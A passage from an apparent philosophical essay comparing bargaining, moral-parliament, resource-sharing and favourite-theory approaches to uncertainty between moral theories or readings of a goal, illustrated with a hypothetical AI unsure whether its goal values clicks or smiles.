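- N scores 0.6 ln 5 + 0.4 ln 8, or about 1.80.

The agent therefore chooses C. No lottery does better, because moving even slightly from C towards A or N lowers the score. C remains the choice for any credence in reading 1 between about 0.47 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the agent randomises between A and C, and the chance of C is five times the credence in reading 2. At a credence of 0.9 in reading 1, it tosses a fair coin, and at 0.99 it gives C a 5% chance. Adding with range normalisation instead switches from C to A outright.

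The agent doesn't need a common unit, because rescaling one reading multiplies every option's product by the same factor. Doubling reading 2's column multiplies every product by 2^0.4, about 1.32, and leaves their order unchanged. In a sum, the same doubling would affect only one of the two terms, so it could change the order. Adding 5 to every number in the column has no effect, because the disagreement value also rises by 5 and the gains stay the same.

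Splitting a reading into identical copies makes no difference either. If reading 2 is split into two copies with a credence of 0.2 each, its factor of y^0.4 becomes y^0.2 × y^0.2, which is equal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as an advantage over the favourite-reading rule. The result depends on using credences as exponents. If every reading entered the product once, whatever its credence, splitting reading 2 would square its factor.

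Greaves points out in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, that the rule can hardly choose between options if the agent has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. No option is a gain on that theory, so its factor is always 0, which makes every product 0. The agent could leave such readings out, but because the rule ignores scale, a reading would then go from counting for nothing to counting in full with even a minute difference between options, as also happens under range normalisation.

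### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Rivals to Nash's rule often keep his other axioms but replace the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The usual complaint about that axiom is that a very good option can reasonably raise what a bargainer expects from the deal, even if nobody chooses it. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace it with a monotonicity axiom and show that the resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution for two bargainers. The new axiom requires that if the most one bargainer can get goes up for every demand the other might make, that bargainer must not end up worse off. Their rule gives both bargainers the same fraction of the largest gain each could have had, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

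In the example, the largest possible gain is 10 on both readings, so the rule picks the point on the frontier where the two utilities are equal. That point is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of C and a 0.4 chance of N, worth 6.8 on each reading. An agent that followed the rule would therefore do nothing 40% of the time. These probabilities match the credences only by coincidence, because the rule does not use credences.

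Suppose A is removed and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). Nash's rule still picks C. But the largest possible gain on reading 1 has dropped from 10 to 8, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery shifts towards reading 2. It now gives C a probability of about 0.3 and N about 0.7, which is worth 5.9 on reading 1 and 7.4 on reading 2. Removing an option the agent was not going to choose has made it much more likely to do nothing.

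Nash's rule is immune to this only if the disagreement point stays fixed. If the agent recalculates the point after losing A, the lowest frontier value on reading 2 becomes 6, which is the value of C. C then offers no gain on reading 2, so the agent picks N.

Credences are also hard to bring into the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The simplest way is to make the fractions proportional to the credences, 0.6 to 0.4, which gives a lottery between A and C worth about 8.2 on reading 1 and 5.5 on reading 2. But if reading 2 is split into two identical copies with a credence of 0.2 each, the proportion becomes 0.6 to 0.2, and the result is worth 9 on reading 1 and 3 on reading 2. Counting reading 2 twice reduces its share, which does not happen under Nash's rule with exponents.

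### The case for compromise

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, and a disagreement point at (0, 0). Nash's rule picks the middle option over every other option and lottery when the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. The favourite-reading rule switches from the third option to the first when that credence passes 0.5.

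However, this example gives no reason to prefer bargaining to adding. If p is the credence in the first theory, the three options have totals of p, 0.7 and 1 − p, so the middle one wins over the same range.

The two methods come apart when a compromise is no better than a weighted average of the extremes. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, a donor called James is unsure whether to spend a fixed budget on poverty or on animal welfare. According to one theory, spending on poverty does enormously more good, and according to the other, spending on animals does. Suppose each dollar does as much good as the one before. If James adds the theories' scores, he should give everything to one cause, unless the totals happen to tie. Under Nash's rule with the lowest available values as the disagreement point, he chooses the share λ for poverty that maximises

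λ^p·(1 − λ)^(1 − p),

where p is his credence in the theory that favours poverty. The maximum is at λ = p, so a credence of 0.6 leads him to give 60% of the budget to poverty and 40% to animals. Many people in his position do feel a strong pull towards splitting the money, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think it close to common sense to split it in proportion to one's credences.

### The coin-toss objection

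Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this result counts in favour of bargaining. The logarithm of the Nash product is Σ pᵢ ln(uᵢ(o) − dᵢ), so the rule maximises the expected logarithm of the gains. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gains grow, which makes the rule averse to options that are good on one theory and bad on another. But each uᵢ(o) is already an average over chance outcomes, so the rule isn't averse to that kind of risk. Suppose James could toss a weighted coin that sends the whole budget to poverty with probability 0.6 and to animals otherwise. On both theories the toss has the same expected utility as the 60–40 split, so the rule ranks them equally. People who want to split their donations would not generally be as happy to toss the coin.

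Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also compare two acts under two equally likely theories and two equally likely states of the world. One act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second, whichever state is real. The other has those values in one state and the reverse in the other. Adding the theories' expected utilities ranks the acts equally. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), Nash's rule prefers the act that varies. Its expected utility is 1.5 on both theories, for a score of 1.5, while the constant act scores √2, or about 1.41. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt grant that the varying act is in a sense the safe one. But each of its outcomes is as uneven as those of the constant act, and the state determines only which theory gets the lower value.

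The happiness AI would have the same problem if A and B were its only options. It would choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and either outcome would be the worst possible on one of its readings. It avoids this when C is available, because C is worth more on both readings than some lottery between A and B.

A preference for tossing coins also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is unrelated to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the credences are equal and only A and B are available. Both have a Nash product of 0, so the rule ranks them equally. The independence axiom then requires that a coin toss between them be no better than choosing A outright. But a fair toss is worth 5 on both readings and has a Nash product of 5, so the rule ranks it above A.

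By Harsanyi's theorem, a rule that violates independence can't be equivalent to maximising one fixed weighted sum. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, explain that any single choice under Nash's rule does maximise some weighted sum, but the weights depend on the solution, so they may change with the next decision. In the example, the gains at C are 8 for reading 1 and 6 for reading 2. Dividing each reading's column by its gain at C gives C a credence-weighted total of 1, ahead of N with 0.91, A with 0.75 and B with 0.67.

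Hänni and Popper use a pair of decisions to argue that the Nash bargaining rule is not rational. With equal weight on two theories and extremes worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rule picks a fair coin toss, which maximises a weighted sum of utilities only if both theories' utilities have the same weight. When the extremes are (2, 0) and (0, 1), it again picks a fair toss, which now maximises the sum only if the second theory's utilities count double. No single set of weights fits both choices unless all the weights are zero. An agent that normalised by range and recalculated the ranges for each decision would change its weights in exactly the same way, so the problem is not specific to bargaining.

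### Replies

A defender can reply that the theories, not Nash's rule, produce the tie between splitting the money and tossing a coin. Suppose one theory ranks a guaranteed gift of $60 above a 60% chance of giving $100. The split then has a higher expected utility than the toss on that theory, and Nash's rule will favour it as long as the split is no worse on the other. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a donor whose two theories both rank a guaranteed donation at least as high as a gamble with the same average. If either theory ranks it strictly higher, the tie disappears. If neither does, it is unclear what reason the agent would have to prefer the split. This is a good reply to the complaint about coins, but it also weakens the case for bargaining, because adding the theories' utilities can also recommend a split when each extra dollar does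 less good than the last.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest another defence themselves. If thousands of donors in James's position each tossed the coin, about 60% of their money would go to poverty, so the population would split its donations even though no individual did. They reject this defence because it uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. They think it is better to work out what one uncertain person should do before asking what happens when many people do it.

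To avoid randomising, Kaczmarek and colleagues, who defend a form of Nash bargaining, suggest that the agent can take the option to which the bargain gives the highest probability. They argue that the purpose of such a theory is to recommend a definite plan. The drawback is that with only A and B available, the happiness AI would always take A, as it would under the favourite-reading rule.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat the violation of the independence axiom as an objection in itself, because any rule that truly differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break one of the axioms of expected utility theory. A defender could go further and argue that a toss is better than either extreme because it gives each reading a chance. Nash allowed that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. This makes sense for Bill and Jack, since either could complain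 if he had no chance. A reading can't complain, and the toss always ends in A or B, so the agent needs some other reason to think the toss better than both. Fairness to readings does not seem a strong enough reason to give up independence.

### The published verdict

In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least the version of expected choiceworthiness that normalises by a statistical measure such as variance. Their reasons are the coin-toss objection and that Nash's rule can give different answers depending on whether an agent takes its decisions separately or together. They add that the matter is not clear-cut, mainly because a very improbable theory is somewhat less likely to determine the choice under bargaining.

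The version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 is more balanced. As Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, bargaining is "not obviously superior" to maximising expected choiceworthiness, but "neither is it clearly inferior". Hänni and Popper still repeat the older verdict, which also appears on the Global Priorities Institute's web page for Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper. Leaving the question open seems right, given how much of the coin-toss objection depends on what each theory implies about risk. The 2019 draft also sets aside the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and other alternatives to Nash's rule, so even a firm verdict against that rule would not have applied to bargaining in general.

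## A parliament of readings, and readings that trade resources

Nash's rule needs a disagreement point, and when the bargainers are readings of a goal, somebody has to choose one. A natural candidate is the result of a vote, since bargainers who fail to agree can vote, and each can predict the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched a scheme of this kind in January 2009, in the blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on issues and then vote, and the morally uncertain person should do whatever the parliament decides.

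Bostrom gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.1 in total utilitarianism and 0.9 in egoism. Her parliament would mostly vote for her own satisfaction, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on nearly everything else in return for the few things they care about most. She might donate part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, called the parliament "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it leaves much open.

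### A lottery that never takes place

An ordinary majority vote would leave the delegates little to bargain about. Suppose the happiness AI has a parliament of 100, with 60 delegates for reading 1 and 40 for reading 2. The 60 could ignore everyone else and vote for A, the best option on their reading, which would give the same result as the favourite-reading rule. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that their votes set the odds of a lottery, so that an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins.

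Newberry and Ord developed this sketch into a fuller proposal. The delegates believe that the vote will be decided by a rule the two call *proportional chances voting*. Before the vote, delegates can trade support across issues, propose new options, or agree on a compromise. Even a large majority has a reason to negotiate, since every vote for an option it hates seems to raise that option's chance of winning. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes wins, so the agent doesn't act on an option that almost none of them supported.

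If the AI's delegates made no deal, each would vote for her favourite, and they would expect A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. That lottery is worth 6 on reading 1 and 4 on reading 2. C is worth 8 on reading 1 and 6 on reading 2, so both groups do better by agreeing to vote for C. Reading 2's delegates would rather agree on N, which is worth 8 to them. But reading 1's delegates refuse, because N is worth only 5 to them, less than the 6 they expect without a deal. The AI therefore does C, and the delegates reach this agreement without comparing the two readings' scales.

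Like C, a deal to cast 60% of the votes for N and 40% for C would beat the lottery for both groups. Reading 1's delegates would expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, and reading 2's would expect 7.2. N would then have the most votes, so the AI would do nothing, which reading 1's delegates had refused to accept as a certainty. Nash's rule with (6, 4) as the disagreement point avoids the problem here by selecting C. But as Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, Newberry and Ord do not say which bargaining model the delegates follow.

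The switch causes more trouble when one reading is much more probable. With a credence of 0.9 in reading 1, the lottery is worth 9 on that reading, so its delegates will not agree to C outright. Both sides would still gain by agreeing to cast, say, 30% of the votes for C and the rest for A, which would raise the expected value from 9 to 9.4 on reading 1 and from 1 to 1.8 on reading 2. But A wins the count, so C has no chance of being chosen, and reading 2's delegates do not get the 30% chance they bargained for.

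### Random dictatorship under another name?

One way to hold the lottery is to put all the ballots in a box and draw one. If every delegate has voted for her favourite, this is the random dictator that Armstrong used as a baseline for normalisation. (Its expected result, the random-dictator point, is also a possible fallback for Nash bargaining.) One could therefore object that proportional chances voting is an old and rather unattractive idea under a new name. Newberry and Ord reply in a footnote that the delegates bargain first, so the ballot drawn may name a compromise that many of them chose with the others' preferences and power in mind, which makes "dictator" a poor description.

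The reply succeeds when a compromise is possible. With all four options available, random dictatorship gives A or B, and the parliament can give C. If A and B are the only options, the delegates have nothing to bargain over. They then expect exactly what random dictatorship would give them, and the AI does A, just as it would under the favourite-reading rule.

Newberry and Ord also say that their parliament, unlike My Favourite Theory, doesn't depend on how finely one divides the theories. Ten varieties of utilitarianism that agree about a choice will vote alike, whether they count as one theory or ten. But slight differences between varieties can split their vote. Suppose reading 1 has two versions with 30 delegates each, one preferring A and the other a near-copy, A′, while the remaining 40 delegates prefer B, the only other option. Delegates who believe the lottery will decide have almost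 no reason to join forces, because the chance of getting A or A′ is 60% either way. The AI therefore does B, the worst option on readings with a total credence of 0.6. If the delegates had known that the option with the most votes wins, the two versions would have had a strong reason to unite. The happiness AI is very vulnerable to this problem because it has many similar readings.

### Kira's dinner

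Newberry and Ord test their proposal on the case of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views, three of which are forms of utilitarianism. One counts only human welfare, another also counts the welfare of animals such as pigs but takes that of clams to be negligible, and the third counts the welfare of all animals. The fourth view forbids eating pork.

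| View | Delegates | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Curry |
| No Pork | 20 | Linguine, curry |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira should order the pie. If she instead picks the dinner most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 30% + 20% = 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Delegates from three of the four views strongly oppose the pie, and those from Animal Welfare also strongly oppose the linguine. No delegate strongly opposes the curry, though few rank it first. Newberry and Ord grant that the case has too little detail for a formal verdict.

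It is harder for curry to win than this suggests. Curry is the worst of the three dinners on Human Welfare, so its 40 delegates gain nothing by agreeing to it, since any lottery among the three is at least as good as certain curry. Without deals, curry gets at most 30 votes. Linguine wins if more than half of the No Pork delegates choose it, and pie wins if fewer than half do.

A deal on linguine looks easier. Suppose the pie, the linguine and the curry are worth 10, 9 and 0 on Human Welfare, and the No Pork delegates would otherwise divide evenly. Without a deal, the expected value for Human Welfare's delegates is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.6. If they and all the No Pork delegates vote for linguine, their expected value rises to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The No Pork delegates get rid of the pie, and Vertebrate Welfare's delegates get a 90% chance of their favourite.

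The parliament could plausibly choose curry if it also had other decisions to make. One dinner matters little on Human Welfare, so its delegates could give it up in exchange for votes on something that matters more to people. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, and this is their main answer to the complaint that voting ignores stakes. Delegates can use as much or as little of their bargaining power on each decision as they like. In a single vote between two options, however, they have nothing to trade, so the parliament ignores stakes, as My Favourite Theory does.

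### Compromise and extreme theories

Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament matches people's intuitions about compromise better than adding does. They consider two options, each excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on the other, and a graph with one theory's scores on each axis and a straight line between the options. Adding never favours a compromise below the line, whatever the credences and the unit, and it favours one above the line only for a limited range of them. They infer that a parliament able to choose such compromises must differ from every form of adding.

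This parliament shouldn't choose an option below the line, though some parliaments may. With two theories, the lottery the delegates expect without a deal is a point on the line, so any option both sides prefer to it must lie above the line. If the happiness AI had 50 delegates for each reading, the lottery between A and B would be worth 5 on both readings, so neither side would trade it for an option worth 4 on both.

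C lies above the line, and in this case the two methods give similar results. C beats the lottery on both readings when the credence in reading 1 is between 0.4 and 0.8. Adding with range normalisation picks C when that credence is between 0.4 and 0.75.

The parliament has a clearer advantage over unnormalised adding when some theory assigns enormous stakes. Multiplying reading 2's column by a billion still leaves C better than the lottery on both readings and N unacceptable on reading 1. A reading with a credence of 0.001 has one delegate in a thousand, however large the stakes it assigns. Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament's verdicts can be intransitive from one decision to the next, and that nobody agrees on what an ideal parliament looks like, so specifying one fully may be as hard as the problem of ideal government.

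### Giving each reading a share

A parliament reaches one decision for everyone. If the agent has divisible resources, such as money or working hours, each reading could instead control a share of them. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, proposes that a person imagine herself as several sub-agents, each fully committed to one moral theory. Each receives a share of her resources equal to her credence in its theory, and they may spend their shares separately or make deals. Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Plant, later formalised this idea as Moral Marketplace Theory.

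They start from the intuition that James, the donor torn between poverty and animal welfare, should split his budget in proportion to his credences. In their own version, Jane is torn between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. As with James, adding would generally lead her to give everything to one cause. They note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently following the principle of proportional splitting.

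The strength of this intuition as evidence is debatable. Rich donors divide their money, which shows that the practice appeals to people but is weak evidence that it is right. Plant himself notes that someone certain of a single theory may still have reason to spread donations if each extra dollar does less good than the last, and this may explain some of the appeal. Kaczmarek and colleagues also restrict the claim to cases like Jane's, in which neither charity helps or hinders the other and the stakes are high on both theories. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions would often fail to meet the second condition.

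### How a trade works

Simply dividing the money can be wasteful. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and to anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to each. The two theories value the result at

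10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each side spends its half on its favourite, then f = c = 0.5 and the two donations cancel, leaving 0 on both theories. If both sides spend their halves on nets, the result is worth 3 on both theories. Neither side would choose nets without a contract, because a dollar spent on its favourite is worth more to it than a dollar spent on nets, whatever the other side does.

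Nash's rule decides which contract they sign, with the outcome of separate spending as the disagreement point. Here that point is (0, 0), so the rule maximises the product of the two values, which simplifies to

9m² − 100(f − c)².

The first term is largest when everything goes to nets, and the second can only reduce the total. The best contract is therefore m = 1, under which Jane gives all her money to nets, a cause that neither theory favours most.

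When the shares are unequal, the larger party may refuse to give everything to nets. Let p be Jane's credence in utilitarianism. Separate spending is worth 10(2p − 1) to the utilitarian side, so it prefers putting everything into nets only when p is below 0.65. Plant considers a similar conflict in which one theory has £1,000 and the other has £1. He suggests that the richer side might tolerate a little opposition rather than compromise, in which case each side would spend its money separately. But both sides would do better if each moved £1 from the fight to the third cause. The richer side's remaining £999 would achieve as much as the full £1,000 did against opposition, and £2 would go to something both sides value.

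The happiness AI could make a similar deal if its four options were ways to use its working hours, with results proportional to the time spent. Spending 60% of the time on A and 40% on B is worth (6, 4), the same as the parliament's lottery. Spending all the time on C is worth (8, 6), and Nash's rule again selects C.

Unlike the version in the previous section, the rule here doesn't use credences as exponents, because the credences have already determined the shares. This difference matters if readings can split, though Kaczmarek and colleagues call it unimportant for their purposes. Suppose reading 2 becomes two identical copies with a credence of 0.2 each. The disagreement point stays at (6, 4), but the gain on reading 2 now enters the product twice, so the best contract gives about 11% of the time to N and the rest to C. This version therefore lacks the immunity to splitting that Plant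 lists among the virtues of internal bargaining. Putting the exponents back would restore that immunity but would count the credences twice.

Shares do limit how much an improbable theory can require of someone. Plant considers a person with a credence of 0.1 in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away a large part of their resources, and the rest in common-sense views on which such generosity is admirable but optional. Adding seems to push her towards giving as much as Singer asks, since his view requires it and the others permit it. With shares, she gives about a tenth of her resources, or slightly more.

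### Choices that cannot be divided

Many decisions involve nothing that can be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace shares of a budget with chances in a lottery. Each theory's chance of making the decision equals its credence, and the theories' representatives can make contracts before the draw.

In their example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals inside and drowns those in the other. If the agent blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. Half-blocking both kills them all, so literally dividing the bricks between the shafts would be the worst choice. The agent gives equal credence to a view on which all the animals count equally and a view on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

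Without a contract, the first representative would save the canaries and the second would save the giraffes. A fair draw between these two options is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Kaczmarek and colleagues value blocking neither shaft at 16 and 8, although their own animal counts give 18 and 9. Either way, both representatives prefer blocking neither shaft to the draw, and Nash's rule selects it.

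No such contract is available in their trolley case. The agent can save two strangers only by pushing a man in front of the trolley, which would kill him. The agent has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires the push and 0.9 in one that forbids it. Any contract that is better by one theory's standards is worse by the other's, so there is a 10% chance that the agent pushes. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, but another finds it "wildly unattractive". To avoid randomisation, the three suggest taking the most likely option, which here spares the man.

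Plant suggests settling such conflicts through trades over time. Someone has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 0.6 in one that permits it, and she would prefer the meat to a salad. A plate of half meat and half salad is a bad compromise because it is still seriously wrong on the first theory and hardly any better than the salad on the second. A lottery between the two meals also ignores the stakes. Plant suggests that she eat the salad and do more charity work later, if charity work matters on the second theory. The second theory has more credence and could instead dictate the choice, but it may need the first theory's cooperation later. The trade also depends on her actually doing the promised charity work.

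Plant also raises a puzzle about learning. His example is a philanthropist who expects further study to move her credences from 40–60 to 50–50. One sub-agent would gain resources from the study and the other would lose them, so they disagree about whether she should do it. A coherent agent couldn't expect its credences to shift in a known direction, because it would already have shifted them. But if the sub-agents share the agent's expectations about the evidence, each expects on average to keep its current share, so none has much reason to spend resources on the study. The sub-agents for the happiness AI's readings would likewise have little reason to ask people what their clicks meant.

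### Trying out the voting rules

Newberry and Ord point out that many rival methods can be described as parliaments with different rules. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. Adding up the readings' scores is range voting, in which every delegate scores each option and the highest total wins. This raises the question of how much the outcome depends on the rule.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to spend charitable money, built an online tool for comparing the rules. A user fills a parliament with delegates for various "worldviews" and picks from a list of hypothetical charitable projects. Each worldview is a set of weights, for example on humans and other animals, on present and future people, and on avoiding risk. Each project has a scale and a profile of whom and what it benefits. The tool uses these to score every project on every worldview,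 and the user then chooses how the parliament decides.

In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues give six worldviews equal numbers of delegates, who must divide a COVID-19 budget among air filters in schools, enforcement of mask mandates, antiviral drugs, vaccine research and vaccination outreach. The delegates and their values stay the same throughout.

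| Rule | What the parliament funds |
|---|---|
| Borda count (points for each project ranked lower, minus points for each ranked higher) | Vaccination outreach only |
| Approval voting | Vaccination outreach and vaccine research |
| Adding | Vaccine research only |
| Maximin (best result for the least satisfied worldview) | All five projects, in fairly even shares |
| A share of the budget for each worldview | A wide spread, with nothing for mask mandates |

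Research wins when the worldviews' scores are added, because two of the six favour it so strongly. Outreach wins the Borda count because every worldview ranks it at least fairly high. My Favourite Theory gives no answer, since no worldview has more delegates than the others.

The same thing happened when Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It used survey answers to guide the composition of the parliament, and gave about two-thirds of the seats to utilitarians of various kinds. My Favourite Theory preferred projects against global catastrophes. Adding divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk, while ranked-choice voting gave it all to shrimp welfare. Approval voting, separate shares and Nash bargaining all spread the money widely.

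Bargaining made little difference under separate shares, and Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains why. As a rule of thumb, two worldviews will agree on a compromise only if it is at least half as good as each one's favourite option, by that worldview's own standards. With equal shares, each side can get half the value of its favourite by acting alone, assuming the other side's spending is worthless to it. With unequal shares, each side's threshold is its share. The happiness AI's readings need a compromise worth at least 6 and 4 respectively, and C is well above both thresholds. Worldviews that care about quite different things will often have no option that meets both thresholds. When their projects cancel each other out, as in the fertility case, the threshold is much lower.

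In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025), who runs Rethink Priorities, applied different rules to one set of credences. Depending on the rule, global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk could each receive 75% or more of the money. Adding one project, on cruel pest control, to a list of nine changed the Borda result substantially. Davis concludes that the choice of rule may matter more than the choice of ethical theory, at least for someone who spreads credence widely, and that the evidence for any one rule is weak.

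Some of this disagreement comes from how the tool applies each rule. Its Borda and ranked-choice votes are between single projects, so they can't recommend a mixture, while approval voting compares whole budgets. By default, delegates approve any budget that gives them at least 80% of their best possible result, a threshold that Davis concedes has no natural value. But the disagreement between adding and separate shares comes from the rules themselves, since both can recommend any division of the budget. Adding moves money to wherever the scores are highest, while separate shares keep some of it with every worldview that has a delegate.

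## The case against treating readings as parties

An agent that sets up a parliament for its readings needs delegates, a voting rule and an account of how the delegates strike deals. It could avoid all of this by acting on its most probable reading, or by asking whoever wrote the goal what they meant.

### Following the most probable reading

Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, argues that ethical systems differ so deeply in how they describe the moral world that nobody can validly compare the strength of a verdict in one with the strength of a verdict in another. Gracely concludes that a person who is unsure between systems should act on the most plausible one, even when it only mildly supports an action that a less plausible system strongly condemns.

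The usual complaint about the favourite-reading rule relies on comparing gains and losses across readings that have no common unit. In the example with clicks and smiles, choosing A over C gains 2 on reading 1 and loses 6 on reading 2. That sounds like a bad trade, but nobody can compare the 2 with the 6 without an exchange rate. Bargaining doesn't need an exchange rate, but somebody has to choose a disagreement point. Applying the favourite-reading rule requires only knowing which reading is most probable.

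The rule has other attractions. Disagreement between readings can't paralyse the agent, and an improbable reading with enormous stakes has no influence. While its credences stay the same, the agent acts on a single utility function, so it isn't vulnerable to a *value pump*, a series of swaps that it accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, adds that many people follow the rule, since they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly.

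In its simplest form, the rule of following one's favourite theory has two faults, which *Moral Uncertainty* treats as fixable. First, when two theories are tied for favourite, the rule permits whatever either one permits. If John is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Second, the rule doesn't distinguish between two acts that the favourite theory permits, even if another theory forbids one of them.

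Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman repaired both faults in a 2014 defence of the rule. When several theories tie for first place, the agent may not act on the one it violated most recently, so after the sabotage John can't switch to the pro-choice view to punish himself. Less probable theories settle ties between acts, but this second repair makes the rule violate the continuity axiom.

### Ten variants at 9 per cent

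The best-known objection concerns how to count theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and gives the other 10% to egoism. She finds ten variants of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each gets 9% and egoism is her favourite theory. Following egoism may require her to do something she is 90% sure is wrong, even though she is 90% sure that an alternative is permissible. Each variant might also turn out to be a bundle of finer variants, so she can never be confident that she has found her favourite.

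Moral theories have names and a literature, and philosophers can argue about which differences between them matter. The number of readings of a goal depends much more on how someone describes them. The click-and-smile goal has a reading for every value of α from 0 to 1, where α is the weight on clicks and the rest goes to smiles. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over these readings, none is more probable than another.

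The agent can also describe the same readings by the ratio of the two weights, r = α/(1 − α). The same credences then have a density of 1/(1 + r)², which is highest at r = 0, so the favourite reading is the one in which only smiles count. If the agent uses the inverse ratio, (1 − α)/α, the favourite is the one in which only clicks count. Its beliefs about the goal are the same in all three descriptions.

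Gustafsson and Torpman's solution is to treat two theories as one if and only if the agent is certain that it will never face a choice on which they differ. This does little to help with the click-and-smile goal, because any two values of α differ on some trade between clicks and smiles, and the agent can hardly be certain that no such trade will come up.

In a counterexample from the philosopher William MacAskill, someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she doesn't know how much more. She gives each version of prioritarianism less credence than she gives utilitarianism. Under a rule that selects the view with the most credence, she must therefore do what utilitarianism recommends, even when that is wrong on every version of prioritarianism.

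Gustafsson answers that if these versions clearly belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and the rule can use it. And if the rule is biased against theories that contain an arbitrary number, the bias may be justified, because arbitrariness is a defect in a theory. Neither answer works well for readings. The value of α is open because the designers never had to choose between clicks and smiles, which is no evidence against any particular value. The natural way to group readings is to put together all the values of α that recommend the same option in the choice at hand, but that produces a different rule, "My Favourite Option", which selects the option most likely to be right.

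This rule does better in the example. Suppose the numbers in the table are clicks and smiles per ten people, so A produces ten clicks and no smiles, and credence is again spread evenly over α.

| Option | Best when α is | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|
| A | above 0.75 | 25% |
| C | between 0.4 and 0.75 | 35% |
| N (do nothing) | between 0.29 and 0.4 | 11% |
| B | below 0.29 | 29% |

The agent picks C however the weights are described, because relabelling a range of readings doesn't change its probability. But the counting problem reappears among the options. If C comes in two slightly different versions, each best on half of C's range, then each version has a probability of 17.5% and B wins. My Favourite Option also ignores how much is at stake, and Gustafsson and Torpman pointed out in 2014 that it is vulnerable to value pumps.

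In 2020 the philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed a more radical solution, dropping theories altogether. The agent spreads its credence over hypotheses about how valuable each option is, then maximises expected value. The number of theories no longer matters, and Carr holds that the agent also no longer has to compare one theory's scale with another's.

*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) shows that dropping theories does not by itself provide a common scale. Aboodi's example is a man who can't decide whether to eat fish because he is torn between the philosophers Peter Singer and W. D. Ross. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising one function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximising another. He can now think about functions instead of theories, but he has no reason to believe the two functions use the same unit.

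A woman called Inti is better placed, because her doubts come from her own conflicting intuitions. She uses the same unit of value for both hypotheses and assumes that the frustration of going without the fish is equally bad under each. If animal suffering is negligible, eating the fish is worth 1 and avoiding it is worth −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, eating it is worth −6 and avoiding it is still worth −1. If she gives the two hypotheses equal credence, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it has an expected value of −1, so she doesn't eat it.

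The happiness AI resembles Inti if it builds all its readings from clicks and smiles and can derive a unit from their agreement on old cases. An AI that received its readings from two departments with separate scoring systems would be more like the man with the blog post and the manuscript. Where Carr's approach is available, it handles counting better than the other proposals. But it is a form of adding, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to keep the favourite-reading rule.

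### When news is on the way

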